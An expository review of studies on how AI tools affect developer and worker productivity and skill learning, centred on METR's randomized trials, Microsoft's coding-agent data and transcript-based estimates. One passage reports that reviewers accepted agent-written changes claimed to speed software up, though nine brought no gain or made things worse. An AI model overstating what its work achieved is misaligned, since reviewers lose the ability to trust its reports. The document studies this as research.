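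The largest recent comparison by seniority shows little difference in gains. Chen and Stratton (2026), whose study aleximas summarizes, used records from about 100,000 engineers at 500 companies that had bought Copilot or Cursor, another AI coding tool. Engineers finished tasks about 9% faster after adoption. The estimates were slightly higher for senior engineers, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Only about half of the engineers had started using the tools a year and a half after their company bought them, so these results describe people who chose to use AI.

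None of these studies establishes whether juniors or seniors gain more from agents. An agent can do work that a junior developer couldn't begin, which favors juniors. But it also returns a long piece of finished code that somebody must review. Beane and colleagues (2025), as aleximas recounts, name three abilities that make people effective with AI coding tools: reading code quickly, knowing when to distrust it, and deciding how its parts should fit together. All three take years of practice to acquire. If that is right, senior developers will gain more from agents as long as the agents' work needs careful review, and this advantage should shrink as agents become more reliable.

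### Performing a task and learning it

A novice who produces expert work with AI has not necessarily become more expert. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested this in the trial of engineers learning an unfamiliar programming library. Those who learned with AI scored 50% on a quiz, compared with 67% for those who learned without it. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. Engineers without AI had run into more errors during the exercise and had to solve them alone, which probably taught them this skill. Those with AI scored lower at every level of experience, not only among beginners.

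How much the engineers learned varied widely with how they used the AI, a chat assistant running on GPT-4o. Four who had it write everything finished fastest, in about 20 minutes, and scored 39%. Seven who asked only conceptual questions took 22 minutes and scored 65%, about as well as the group without AI. Another four, who repeatedly asked it to find and fix their mistakes, were the slowest and scored lowest, at 31 minutes and 24%. These groups are tiny and the engineers chose their own approach, so more capable or curious people may simply have asked better questions.

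In an earlier pilot of the same experiment with 20 engineers, those with AI were clearly faster, and 90% of them finished within the time limit, compared with 60% of the others. Screen recordings showed that people without AI got stuck on ordinary Python syntax unrelated to the new library. Shen and Tamkin added a few syntax hints to the instructions, and in the main trial the time advantage almost disappeared. Both samples were small, so chance may have played a part. Still, much of the AI's apparent speed gain seems to have come from providing basic knowledge that a few lines of text could provide just as well.

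*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when people lose access to AI. In three randomized trials, 1,222 people recruited online worked through fraction problems or reading questions, either alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three final problems.

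In all three trials, people who had used AI did worse on the final problems, after losing access to it. In the first trial, they solved 57% and the others 74%, but the trial excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, and weak participants with AI could pass that filter by copying its answers. The second trial used a pretest to avoid this, and the gap was smaller, at 71% against 77%. In the reading trial, the scores were 76% and 89%. People who had lost the AI also skipped more questions, although in the second trial this difference could have been chance. Most of the AI group in the second trial said they had mainly asked for answers, and these participants did worst on the final problems. Those who had asked for hints did about as well as people who had never had AI.

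These trials lasted about 15 minutes, and participants did the final problems immediately after losing access to the AI, so the results can't show whether the harm lasts until the next day. Pay didn't depend on correct answers, so participants lost no money by giving up. Part of the effect may be only missed practice, since the control group had just worked through a dozen similar problems on their own, though that is still a real loss when the exercise is meant to provide practice.

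Brynjolfsson and colleagues' support workers, by contrast, stayed faster when their tool crashed. They had used it for months rather than minutes, and customers' replies showed them whether the suggestions they sent had worked, whereas someone who copies the answer to a fraction problem sees only the answer. The support workers also kept doing the same job, so they could reuse what they had read. Whether AI teaches a skill or replaces it may therefore depend on how people use it and how much feedback they get. Measuring output with AI doesn't distinguish learning from replacement.

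Yao (2026) points out in *When the Scaffold Stays On* that two competitive programmers can submit the same AI-assisted solution when one has used AI to practice better and the other has used it to avoid practicing. Yao followed 10,419 users of an online practice site from 2018 to 2025 and linked them to supervised contests that ban AI. The records are consistent with the contests admitting the first kind of programmer and screening out the second, though nobody assigned the programmers to use AI in either way.

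*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar gap with logic puzzles. People's scores with AI overstated how well they did later without it. Those who had asked for help later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't, although people who found the puzzles hard may have been more likely to ask.

Long-term evidence is scarce because the largest datasets don't measure learning. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), records of everyday AI use contain millions of observations but no measure of what people learned, while experiments that do measure it have about a thousand participants at most. When new staff using AI catch up with experienced colleagues, their company usually can't tell how many of the new staff could do the job if the AI were unavailable.

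### One model, several averages

Suppose Nadia's insurance company tests one model in four offices. With the model, novices write 30% more reports and experts write 10% fewer, because the experts spend time correcting drafts they would have written better themselves. These figures are invented. The 10% drop is harsher than the result in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study, where the best workers lost a little quality but solved about as many problems as before. If *s* is the share of novices in an office, the average gain per worker is 30*s* − 10(1 − *s*) percent.

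| Novices in the office | Average gain per worker |
|---|---|
| 90% | +26% |
| 50% | +10% |
| 30% | +2% |
| 10% | −6% |

The average effect is zero when a quarter of the staff are novices. A reader would call the model a great success after seeing only the first office, but would conclude that it doesn't work after seeing only the last. A trial in the third office would probably report no significant effect, even though the model changed everybody's output.

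The gain in an office's total output is different again, because experts produce more to begin with. If novices write six reports a week without AI and experts write twelve, an office with five of each writes 90. With the model, the novices write 39 and the experts 54, for a total of 93. The workers' individual gains average 10%, but the office's output rises only 3.3%.

The mix of novices and experts can also hide progress. Next year's model might raise novices' output by 40% and no longer slow experts down, making it better for both groups. If the company tests it in an office where 20% of the staff are novices, the average gain is 8%, which looks like a steep decline from the 26% in last year's trial at the first office. Researchers can avoid this mistake by reporting novices and experts separately and then applying the same mix to both years. This requires enough people in each group,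 and many trials are too small.

Outside trials, the mix of novices and experts also depends on who takes up AI. In Denmark, according to aleximas, workers who adopted ChatGPT had earned more than others before it existed, but workers were slightly less likely to adopt it with each extra year of experience. A survey of users would therefore include too many high earners and too few experienced workers.

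Novices' results are better evidence of what a model can do by itself. The more work a novice hands over, the closer the finished product is to the model's own, so a novice's sudden success at writing press releases is evidence that the model can write them. The evidence is weaker if the task came with hints or if, as in Liu and colleagues' trials, the researchers had given the model the answers. Experts' results show whether the model adds anything to what a skilled person already does. When experts gain on difficult work, the model is probably contributing something useful at that level. When they don't, the model may be too weak, but the task may also have left them little room to improve, or they may have ignored a tool that could have helped.

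## Why did a trial find experienced developers slower, and why could it not be repeated?

In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when allowed to use AI. The AI lacked the developers' deep knowledge of their projects, and much of what it wrote needed repair. METR began a second trial in August 2025, and the developers in it were probably faster with AI. But by then many developers refused to work without AI or held back the tasks where they expected it to help most, so METR could not tell how large the gain was.

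### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

Becker and colleagues recruited 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and offer to improve. On average, they had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits to it. The projects were about ten years old, averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and had strict standards for accepting changes.

Each developer listed real work that the project needed, such as fixing a reported bug or adding a feature, and split any task likely to take more than two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. METR then used a simulated coin toss to decide which tasks could involve AI, allowing it on 136 and ruling it out on 110. Setting the list before the toss avoids the distortion that splitting up work can cause in counts of pull requests.

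On the AI tasks, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat window and an agent that can edit files and run commands. The models were mainly Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were close to the best available when the developers did most of the work, in February and March 2025. On the other tasks, they could search the web but not use generative AI. METR paid $150 an hour for both kinds of task, so hourly pay gave developers no extra reason to work slowly on the AI tasks. The developers recorded their screens and logged their own working time, including time spent on corrections reviewers requested.

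METR estimated the effect with this regression:

log *T* = α + β·*AI* + δ·log *F* + ε

Here *T* is the time a task took, *AI* is 1 if a coin flip assigned the task to allow AI and 0 if it didn't, and *F* is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. The last term, ε, covers everything else that affected the time. The number e^β is the time with AI divided by the time without it, for tasks with the same forecast. It was 1.19, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.02 to 1.39.

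The forecasts matter because the tasks randomly assigned to AI happened to be slightly harder. Developers expected those tasks to take an average of 116 minutes without AI, and the others 106. Comparing average times shows a 34% slowdown, part of which comes from this imbalance. Misreported hours don't seem to explain the rest. On tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 25% when measured by recording length and 24% when measured by the developers' own logs.

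### What the developers believed

Before starting, developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. After finishing, they believed it had cut their time by 20%. METR also offered 34 economists and 54 machine-learning specialists money for accurate predictions. On average, the economists expected a cut of 39% and the machine-learning specialists expected 38%.

METR (2025) explained how it had presented the trial to the public, and judged this gap between belief and measurement better established than the slowdown itself. The confidence interval for the slowdown comes close to zero at one end, but all of it is far from a 20% saving. METR still put the slowdown in its headline because it trusted the measurement and did not want to play down a result that conflicted with its own earlier work on AI agents' capabilities.

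The developers probably misjudged how long their tasks would have taken without AI. Suppose a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it. A developer who logs the 119 minutes correctly but believes that AI saved 20% must think the task would have taken about 149 minutes without it. Nothing corrects that belief, because nobody repeats the same task by hand.

Still, the developers' forecast times correlated with actual times at about 0.6, both with AI and without it. On the tasks where they expected AI to save the most time, a third or more, they were not slowed down. They seem to have known fairly well which tasks suited AI, while overestimating how much it helped on all of them.

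### Why AI might have slowed them down

METR examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown, using the recordings, interviews and comparisons among groups of tasks. It found support for five, evidence against six and no clear answer on the other nine. The groups were small, so METR treats the results as suggestive.

The best-supported explanations are that the developers already knew their work well and that the AI was unreliable. Developers lost more time on kinds of task they had done often. On unfamiliar tasks, AI could help a great deal. One developer, using a feature called Git hooks for the first time, thought the work would have taken three hours longer without it. On familiar code, developers relied on unwritten knowledge that the AI had no access to, such as which odd-looking line had to stay because older programs depended on it. They also found that the AI performed badly on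 very large files and projects.

The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Just over half said they often had to make major changes to its code. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding the work and solving it by hand. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing instructions for the AI, waiting for it, checking its output and sitting idle.

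In preliminary tests, agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on their own could often write the core of a change that these projects needed, so the slowdown does not show that the models were incapable of the work. The agents typically left out important documentation or tests, or broke the project's style rules. A model can therefore do well on a benchmark without speeding up developers, because many of these attempts would pass a test that checks only whether the new feature works but would still leave a maintainer with an afternoon of work.

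Developers were free to ignore the AI, so a slowdown could last only if they didn't notice it or didn't mind it. METR supports over-optimism as one explanation. Developers may also have accepted slower work because it was easier, but METR could not tell whether this contributed. Developers gave mixed reports of how much effort the work took, though 69% kept using Cursor after the trial, which suggests that they found some benefit in it.

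METR could more confidently rule out some mundane explanations for the slowdown. Developers used AI in only three of 54 recordings of tasks that prohibited it, and they used it on most tasks that allowed it. The slowdown was still 21% when METR excluded developers who had failed to finish an assigned task.

### A participant's account

Domenic Denicola, who maintains jsdom, a JavaScript project that imitates much of a web browser, did 19 of the trial's 246 tasks over about a month of weekends. Nine of them allowed AI. One of those nine, an investigation of slow tests, took 4 hours and 7 minutes instead of the expected 30 minutes. Another, writing a large number of tests, took 4 hours and 20 minutes instead of an hour. Denicola wondered whether the random assignment had happened to allow AI on tasks that were harder than expected. But some estimates for the tasks without AI were badly wrong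 too, and such errors should roughly cancel out across all 246 tasks.

Denicola lost time repeatedly checking the tests that Cursor's agent wrote and rewriting its instructions, because the agent did not follow the conventions in neighboring files. After a while it would produce three or four good tests in a row, then go wrong in some bizarre way that required a fresh start. The models were also poor at turning web standards into code, though these standards are written almost like programs. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept trying to add a constant that is not in the relevant standard, and generated long justifications for it.

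Getting the agent to do repetitive work felt like a game, and Denicola enjoyed it more than typing similar code repeatedly. For the tasks without AI, Denicola sat in front of a recorder and coded without distraction. After rereading the notes, Denicola was not surprised that working with AI had been slow even though it felt fast. Denicola had worked on one task at a time, and proposed instead running many agents at once and reviewing each one's work while the others continued. Agents that could work this way were only beginning to appear.

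### How strong are the criticisms?

Many readers suspected that the developers were slower because they hadn't learned to use the tools. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that 56% of them had never used Cursor, and that the one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience was faster with AI. Nate Rush, who co-led the trial, replied that earlier studies had found gains among people with no more practice than these developers. More than 90% of the participants had used language models before, and the outside forecasters knew about their limited experience with Cursor and still expected AI to save them a lot of time.

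The slowdown was also about the same after METR left out each developer's first eight AI tasks, so a few hours of practice would not have removed it. The trial can't rule out that hundreds of hours would have. Rush also noted that heavy users of AI may get worse at working without it, in which case they would show a larger uplift even if AI had not made them faster than they used to be.

The computer scientist Ben Recht (2025) objected to the statistics. Developers chose the order of their tasks after learning the result of each coin toss. That order may affect how long a task takes, because people tire during the day and get faster as they practice with a new tool. If developers saved the AI tasks for when they were tired, AI would look worse than it was. No participant reported doing this, but METR acknowledged the possibility and could not rule it out because it had no record of their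 whole working day.

Recht also complained that the regression assumes AI changes the time of every task by the same proportion. This objection is less serious, because random assignment lets the regression estimate an average effect even if AI speeds up some tasks and slows down others. The small number of developers is a more serious problem. METR's calculation treats the 246 tasks as separate observations, but they came from only 16 developers, three quarters of whom were slower with AI. The confidence interval therefore doesn't fully reflect how different the result might have been with 16 other developers. Recht thought this design couldn't produce a precise estimate, but still accepted that people were far too optimistic about AI.

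These criticisms weaken the 19% figure more than the conclusion that AI wasn't saving these developers much time. They also have little bearing on what AI did for other people. METR itself warned that the result did not show that AI slowed most developers or would slow the same developers a year later.

### The second trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025, after agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex had become more widely used. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined. Together they provided data on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories, some of which were smaller and newer than those in the first trial. Developers again described each task before METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on it.

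| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero. More seriously, METR's Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, called their own data "an unreliable signal" of AI's current effect, mainly because of who had declined to take part. Some online posts still presented the 18% as METR's new finding. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, warned readers that it was not.

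A growing share of developers didn't want to do half of their work without AI, even for pay and on tasks they chose themselves. Those who declined to take part were probably among the developers who expected the most from AI, and the trial had no data on them. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so developers gave up less money by refusing. The refusals therefore don't clearly show that AI had become more useful, though METR thinks developers' higher expectations of AI were the main cause.

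Developers who did take part could choose which tasks to submit. When METR asked, 30% to 50% said they had held some back because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand, because it would be painful if they were randomly assigned to be done without AI. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

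Other tasks entered the trial but were never finished. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if it was randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of these. Suppose two tasks that looked alike turn out to need five hours and 15 hours by hand. If the developer gives up on the second, the average recorded time without AI is five hours instead of ten, so the time with AI is compared with a figure that is much too low. METR's correction for forecast difficulty can't fix this, because the forecasts for the two tasks were the same.

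Some participants had trouble reporting their hours with agents, which could also distort the results. A task might take 40 minutes by hand. With an agent, the developer spends ten minutes on instructions and review, and works on something unrelated for the 50 minutes that the agent needs. If the developer logs the full hour, the task appears to take 50% longer with AI, but if they log only the ten minutes, it appears to take 75% less time.

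Some developers also said that the quality of their finished work differed between the two conditions. Others said that agents had changed the kinds of task they attempted, which raises the separate problem of substitution between tasks. METR judged these problems less severe than the refusals and withheld tasks, and concluded that its estimates were probably a lower bound on the true gain. That conclusion is reasonable but not certain, because errors in logged time or differences in quality could bias the result in either direction.

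### How withheld tasks hide a gain

An invented example shows how much the choice of tasks can matter. A developer has 100 tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI cuts 60 of them to nine hours each and the other 40 to two hours each. The total falls from 1,000 hours to 620 (60 × 9 + 40 × 2), a saving of 38%. The developer then starts to hold back the tasks on which AI helps most.

| Tasks that enter the trial | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Apparent saving |
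|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 1,000 | 620 | 38% |
| 80, with half of the 40 withheld | 800 | 580 | 27.5% |
| 60, with all of the 40 withheld | 600 | 540 | 10% |

Random assignment is fair in every row, and the comparison is correct for the tasks that enter the trial, but it doesn't measure the effect on tasks that are left out. A regression on logarithms like METR's would give gains of 51%, 38% and 10% instead, which shrink just as clearly. The figures differ because that regression averages proportional changes, which gives very large cuts in time more influence.

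METR noted that the selection seemed to affect only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. But a minority of tasks can account for most of the time saved, as in this example, where the 40 tasks account for 320 of the 380 hours. The first trial suggests that developers can tell roughly which tasks those are.

Better AI can even lower the measured gain. Suppose an older model had cut the same 40 tasks only to eight hours each, while the other 60 took nine. The true saving was 14%, and a trial would have measured 14% because the developer had little reason to withhold any tasks. The new model saves 38%, but if the developer now withholds all 40 tasks, a second trial would measure 10%. A reader comparing the two trials would wrongly conclude that AI had become less useful.

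### An independent reanalysis

METR published the data from both trials, which let others look for variation in AI's effect. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) pooled the returning and new developers and found that AI cut task time by about 6%. The cut was 12% on tasks where the developer had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. Estimated cuts for individual developers reached 25%.

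To estimate how the missing work might change the average, TFD assumed that half of the tasks and half of the developers were missing, and that they resembled those with the largest gains in the data. This raised the estimated time saving to about 20%. TFD presented this as a rough exercise, not a best guess, and gave no confidence intervals. It had also chosen the one-hour threshold partly because it produced a larger difference.

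The assumption that half the tasks were withheld may be too high, since 30% to 50% is the share of developers who withheld some tasks, not the share of tasks they withheld. But the assumed gains may be far too small. A task that AI cuts from 20 hours to two has a saving of 90%, far more than the 12% that TFD found on the most promising tasks in the trial. The reanalysis makes it plausible that selection hid a good part of the gain, but the full figure could have been higher or lower than 20%.

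### From early 2025 to late 2026

In early 2025, AI probably slowed down experienced developers on large projects they knew well, and it almost certainly saved them much less time than they thought. By late 2025, AI was probably saving developers like these some time. METR based that view partly on conversations with participants, and its data are only weak evidence of how much the effect had changed.

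The change between the trials is somewhat better supported than the late-2025 gain by itself. The ratio of time with AI to time without it was 1.19 in the first trial and 0.82 among the returning developers, a fall of 31%. If the two estimates are independent, their confidence intervals imply a fall of roughly 5% to 50%. Withheld tasks would make the true fall larger. But only ten of the 16 developers returned, and AI may have slowed them less than the others in the first trial.

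Neither trial tested the AI of late 2026. The first used models from before Claude 4, and the second used the agents of late 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' AI research abilities were also becoming harder to measure. Anyone who cites the 19% slowdown as a fact about current AI is relying on a comparison more than a year and a half old.

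METR has not published another trial of the same kind. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, lists a survey, observational evidence and economic modelling of how AI affects software work, but no new experiment with developers. METR had considered assigning each developer to use AI on every task or on none. That design would have prevented developers from withholding only the tasks that suited AI, but even fewer people would have agreed to take part if they risked losing AI altogether. Bowley doubts that any controlled experiment is still practical when everyone uses AI.

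In late November, METR tried a design that doesn't require anyone to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which all participants tried to speed up the same program, which fine-tunes an AI model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast.

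METR chose the task, so participants could not hold back the work that suited AI best. Everyone also had a capable model, so they had less reason to refuse. But the result covers a single task and compares one model with another, so the speedup over working without AI depends on how much Opus 4.6 already helped. Fable 5 would make people about 3.6 times as fast as people without AI if Opus 4.6 already made them twice as fast at this task, but only 1.8 times as fast if Opus 4.6 gave them no help.

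## What can be measured when people will not work without AI?

When developers refuse to work without AI, researchers have to estimate how those developers would have performed without it. They can compare people who adopt a tool with people who don't, or compare one person's weeks of heavy use with weeks of none. They can also ask an AI model, or the workers themselves, how long finished work would have taken by hand. METR listed work records and questionnaires among its alternatives when its second trial had problems. The 2026 studies of coding agents all suggest gains, but most of their known errors exaggerate those gains.

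### Adopters and their colleagues

In early 2026 Microsoft offered its engineers two command-line agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. A developer types an instruction into a terminal, and the agent edits files and runs commands to carry it out. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) examines the records of tens of thousands of engineers up to the end of April. It estimates that adopters merged 24.0% more pull requests than they would have without these agents, with a 95% interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. The engineers already had Copilot in their code editors for years before this, so the estimate covers the extra gain from command-line agents, not the whole effect of AI.

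The estimate compares adopters, the engineers who used either agent in the week of January 5, with a *synthetic control* built from engineers who never used one. Murphy-Hill and colleagues randomly divided a sample of these non-users into ten groups and calculated how many pull requests each group merged per person per day. They fitted a statistical model to the 461 days before the rollout to relate the adopters' average to the ten groups' averages. They then used the model and the ten groups' averages over the next 115 days to predict what the adopters would have merged without agents. The gain is the difference between actual and predicted output, divided by predicted output.

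Suppose the adopters had always merged 1.5 times as many pull requests as the comparison engineers. If the comparison engineers average two a week after the rollout, the model predicts three for the adopters. If the adopters merge 3.72, the gain is 24%. A public holiday slows both groups, so its effect cancels out. But if the adopters' own product shipped that spring, the estimated gain from the agents would wrongly include the extra work.

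To test their method, Murphy-Hill and colleagues pretended that the rollout had happened on October 6, 2025, three months early. A sound method should find no effect at that date, and theirs estimated −1.1% (interval −10.6% to +8.6%), so the adopters were not already pulling ahead of their colleagues in the autumn. This placebo test can't rule out a change in January, such as a new project that gave engineers both a reason to try an agent and more code to write.

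Developers do seem to start new projects and adopt new tools at the same time. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* followed 5,346 developers on GitHub, the site where most open-source projects keep their code. In the month they first used Claude Code, the number of programming languages they worked in rose by 2.5, from an average of 0.9. Roughly two thirds of that rise remained when the researchers ignored every commit that Claude had co-written. The paper points out that a developer who decides to write an application in an unfamiliar language may install Claude Code for that reason. The project would then have caused the adoption, and a before-and-after comparison would reverse cause and effect.

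Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, checked for this problem by applying their method to tools without AI. They studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers and matched each adopter with someone who was active in the same week one year earlier. They avoided controls from the same year because those people might be using AI without leaving any public trace. As a result, the estimate can include the effects of anything else that changed during the year.

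Developers' own commits were about 109% higher between 21 and 30 weeks after they started using an agent that works alongside them. Subscribers to GitHub Pro, a paid plan without AI features, were more active in the first weeks but had no lasting gain. Developers who adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software, settled at about 23% more commits. People tend to adopt tools when they have a lot to do, but Docker may also have made them more productive, so Demirer and colleagues treat 23% as an upper limit on the bias from the timing of adoption.

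That limit is almost as large as Microsoft's 24% gain. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because Demirer and colleagues counted commits to public projects, while the Microsoft figure is for pull requests merged inside a company. Still, busy periods alone might produce a gain of about a quarter, but they could hardly explain a doubling.

### The same engineer in different weeks

Murphy-Hill and colleagues also made a *within-person comparison*, which sets each engineer's weeks with an agent against the same engineer's weeks without one. They used this regression:

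log E[*P*] = α + τ + β(*d*)

Here E[*P*] is the expected number of pull requests an engineer merges in a given week. α is that engineer's usual level, τ covers whatever affected the whole company that week, and β(*d*) is the change in weeks when the engineer used an agent on *d* days. Expected merges in such a week are e^β(*d*) times those in a week with no use. Engineers merged 15.0% more pull requests in weeks with three days of use and 50.1% more in weeks with five or more.

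Differences between weeks can produce this pattern, though differences in skill or enthusiasm between people can't, because each person is compared only with themselves. For example, an engineer might merge one pull request on every day spent coding, and open the agent on each of those days even though it doesn't help at all. That engineer would merge three pull requests in a week with three coding days and two days of meetings, and five in a week with five coding days. The increase of 67% would make the agent appear to have a strong effect. In Microsoft's data, weeks with at least five days of use had about 31% more merged pull requests than weeks with three.

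Murphy-Hill and colleagues therefore call the relationship an association. They also note that engineers may have had easier tasks in weeks of heavy AI use. An earlier analysis of Copilot, which Murphy-Hill also worked on, accounted for effort and still found gains, so the pattern probably doesn't only reflect how many days engineers spent coding.

The gains were smallest at middle levels of seniority. At three days of use a week, mid-level engineers merged 21.3% more pull requests, while engineers below that level and managers above it gained more. The newest and longest-serving staff also gained more than those in between. This pattern matches neither the usual finding that novices gain most nor the opposite finding.

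Each end may have its own explanation. People in their first year get faster as they learn the job, with or without an agent, and excluding anyone with less than six months' service may not have removed this effect. Senior staff spend much of their time in meetings and reviews, and an agent can work during that time. One principal-level developer described giving the agent a prompt and then switching to a design document or a meeting. The regression can't separate such differences in how people work from differences in how much the agent helps.

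The difference between the two agents is even harder to interpret. Engineers merged 24.9% more pull requests in weeks when they used Copilot CLI, but only 11.4% more in weeks when they used Claude Code. Outside Microsoft, developers generally preferred Claude Code for autonomous work at the time. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest that engineers used the tools for different tasks, or that Copilot CLI fitted Microsoft's way of working better. In either case, the more capable agent could have the smaller measured gain.

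The result also favors a product of the researchers' employer. All three work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools and owns GitHub. They disclose this and say it may have shaped their questions and interpretation. Outsiders can't easily repeat the analysis because it relies on internal usage logs and personnel records.

### Gains that fade and gains that last

An earlier study of public projects, *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025), found that the gain from an agent disappeared within months. It compared 806 GitHub projects that had added a settings file for Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects that had not. Its method, *difference-in-differences*, subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change among adopters, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues did for customer support workers. For example, if monthly commits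 rose from 100 to 130 in projects with Cursor and from 100 to 110 in the others, the estimated effect would be 20 commits. The study found no sign that the two groups had been diverging before the adopters added Cursor.

In their first month with Cursor, projects had about 55% more commits than expected and several times as many new lines of code. The increase in commits fell to 14.5% in the second month, and after that neither measure showed a clear gain. Warnings from an automatic code checker rose by 30% and code complexity by about 42%, and these increases lasted. Much of this reflected the projects' growth, but complexity was still about 9% higher after He and colleagues allowed for size and pace of work.

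Messier code slows later work, but it seems unlikely to be the whole reason the gain vanished. The researchers estimate that complexity would have had to triple, or warnings increase fivefold, to cancel Cursor's benefit. They think many developers also became frustrated with the tool and used it less. Projects continued to produce more code in months when someone was still adjusting the Cursor settings. If the gain faded mainly because developers used Cursor less, the decline reflects their behavior more than the tool's capability.

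At Microsoft the gain was 29.4% in February and 20.0% in March and April. Both intervals exclude zero, but they overlap widely, so the drop could be chance. The agents were a year or more newer than most of those in the Cursor study, and a company can keep its staff using a tool that volunteers would drop. Microsoft's monthly figures also track a fixed group of people who were using an agent in the first week of the rollout. This is decent evidence that early users kept their gains for four months, but people who started later may have gained less or given up sooner.

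Both studies count output without measuring its value, and a merged change can be faulty. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) re-ran 30 merged changes that agents claimed had made software faster. Reviewers had accepted all 30, but three fell short of the claimed improvement and nine brought no significant improvement or made things worse. The other 18 improved speed as claimed.

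Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, examined 37,623 pull requests from five agents and found that quality depended on the vendor, so it would be wrong to discount all agents' work by the same amount. Developers later reversed 6.1% of the changes written by OpenAI's Codex, about half the rate for changes written by people.

### Estimating the hours from finished work

A record of what someone did with an agent can replace the comparison group if a judge can tell how long the same work would have taken by hand. METR tried this with 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. One AI model shortened the transcripts, and another, GPT-5, estimated how many hours an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful parts. METR instructed the judge to count failed attempts, abandoned work and time spent configuring the agent as zero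 hours.

METR estimated the time people spent by dividing the day into ten-minute windows and counting each one in which they typed at least one message. A window counted only once even if several agents were running. Dividing the judge's hours by the counted hours gave time savings of about 1.5 to 13 times, depending on the person. The count can be too high, because a single short message counts as ten minutes, or too low, because half an hour of silently reading the agent's code is not counted.

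METR checked the judge against 34 estimates by its staff. The judge's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of the staff's, and usually higher. One reason is that the engineers were specialists in their own work and would have been faster than the generic engineer on whom the judge based its estimates. The judge also tended to count a session as successful when someone closed it without complaint, and it could not detect when a later session undid the work of an earlier one. When several of the staff estimated their own savings on particular days, all their figures were lower than those from the transcript method.

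Even perfect estimates of hours would overstate the gain, because people do things with an agent that they would otherwise skip. METR examined a set of eight pull requests and found that the staff member would not have done three and a half of them without AI. These made up about 47% of the estimated hours. Transcripts also leave out the parts of the day when AI doesn't help. In METR's example, a researcher spends four hours coding at four times the usual speed and four hours in meetings. Without AI, the same work would take 20 hours instead of eight, so the overall gain is 2.5 times. METR therefore treats its figures as a soft upper bound. It is soft because someone might gain even more on work that the transcripts don't record.

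The person with the largest time savings usually had more than two agents running at once, while the others mostly had one. METR's earlier trials had developers work on one task at a time, so the trials may have missed a benefit of running agents in parallel. But someone with four agents to keep busy may also start giving them less important work.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, applied a version of this method to the public repository of OpenAI's Codex. The group had no transcripts and no record of hours worked. It asked three AI models to estimate how long the code in each merged pull request would have taken to write without AI. It then divided the median estimate among the days on which the contributor had saved changes, and counted the days on which one person produced more than 24 hours' worth of unassisted work. Such a day suggests a speedup, because nobody could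 do that much work in a day without AI.

Among 41 core contributors, these days made up 2% of the total in the second quarter of 2025 and 8% a year later. The 2% is only two days out of 101. The share was about 1% over the following six months, so nearly all of the rise came in 2026.

The trend in estimated hours is more reliable than their level. The three models ranked the pull requests almost identically, but on a typical one the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. In the latest quarter, estimated work exceeded 24 hours on 8% of days, which were counted as impossible, and exceeded 12 hours on 25%. If the true times were twice the estimates, the share of impossible days would be 25%. A constant error like this would not create a rising trend, but other changes could. For example, if agents came to write longer code for the same purpose, the estimated hours might grow even though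 engineers achieved no more. The daily totals can also mislead, because a contributor who works privately for a week and saves everything on Friday would appear to have done it all that day.

Epoch AI calls its figures an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently. The figures also describe OpenAI engineers working on their own coding agent, who are among the people best placed to benefit.

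### Asking the workers

Surveys can cover work that leaves no public record, and researchers can use them to ask about value directly. In METR's 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, the median reported gain was 3 times in speed but only 1.4 to 2 times in value. Respondents had to imagine what they would have done without AI, so METR asked about value in several ways to see whether the answers agreed.

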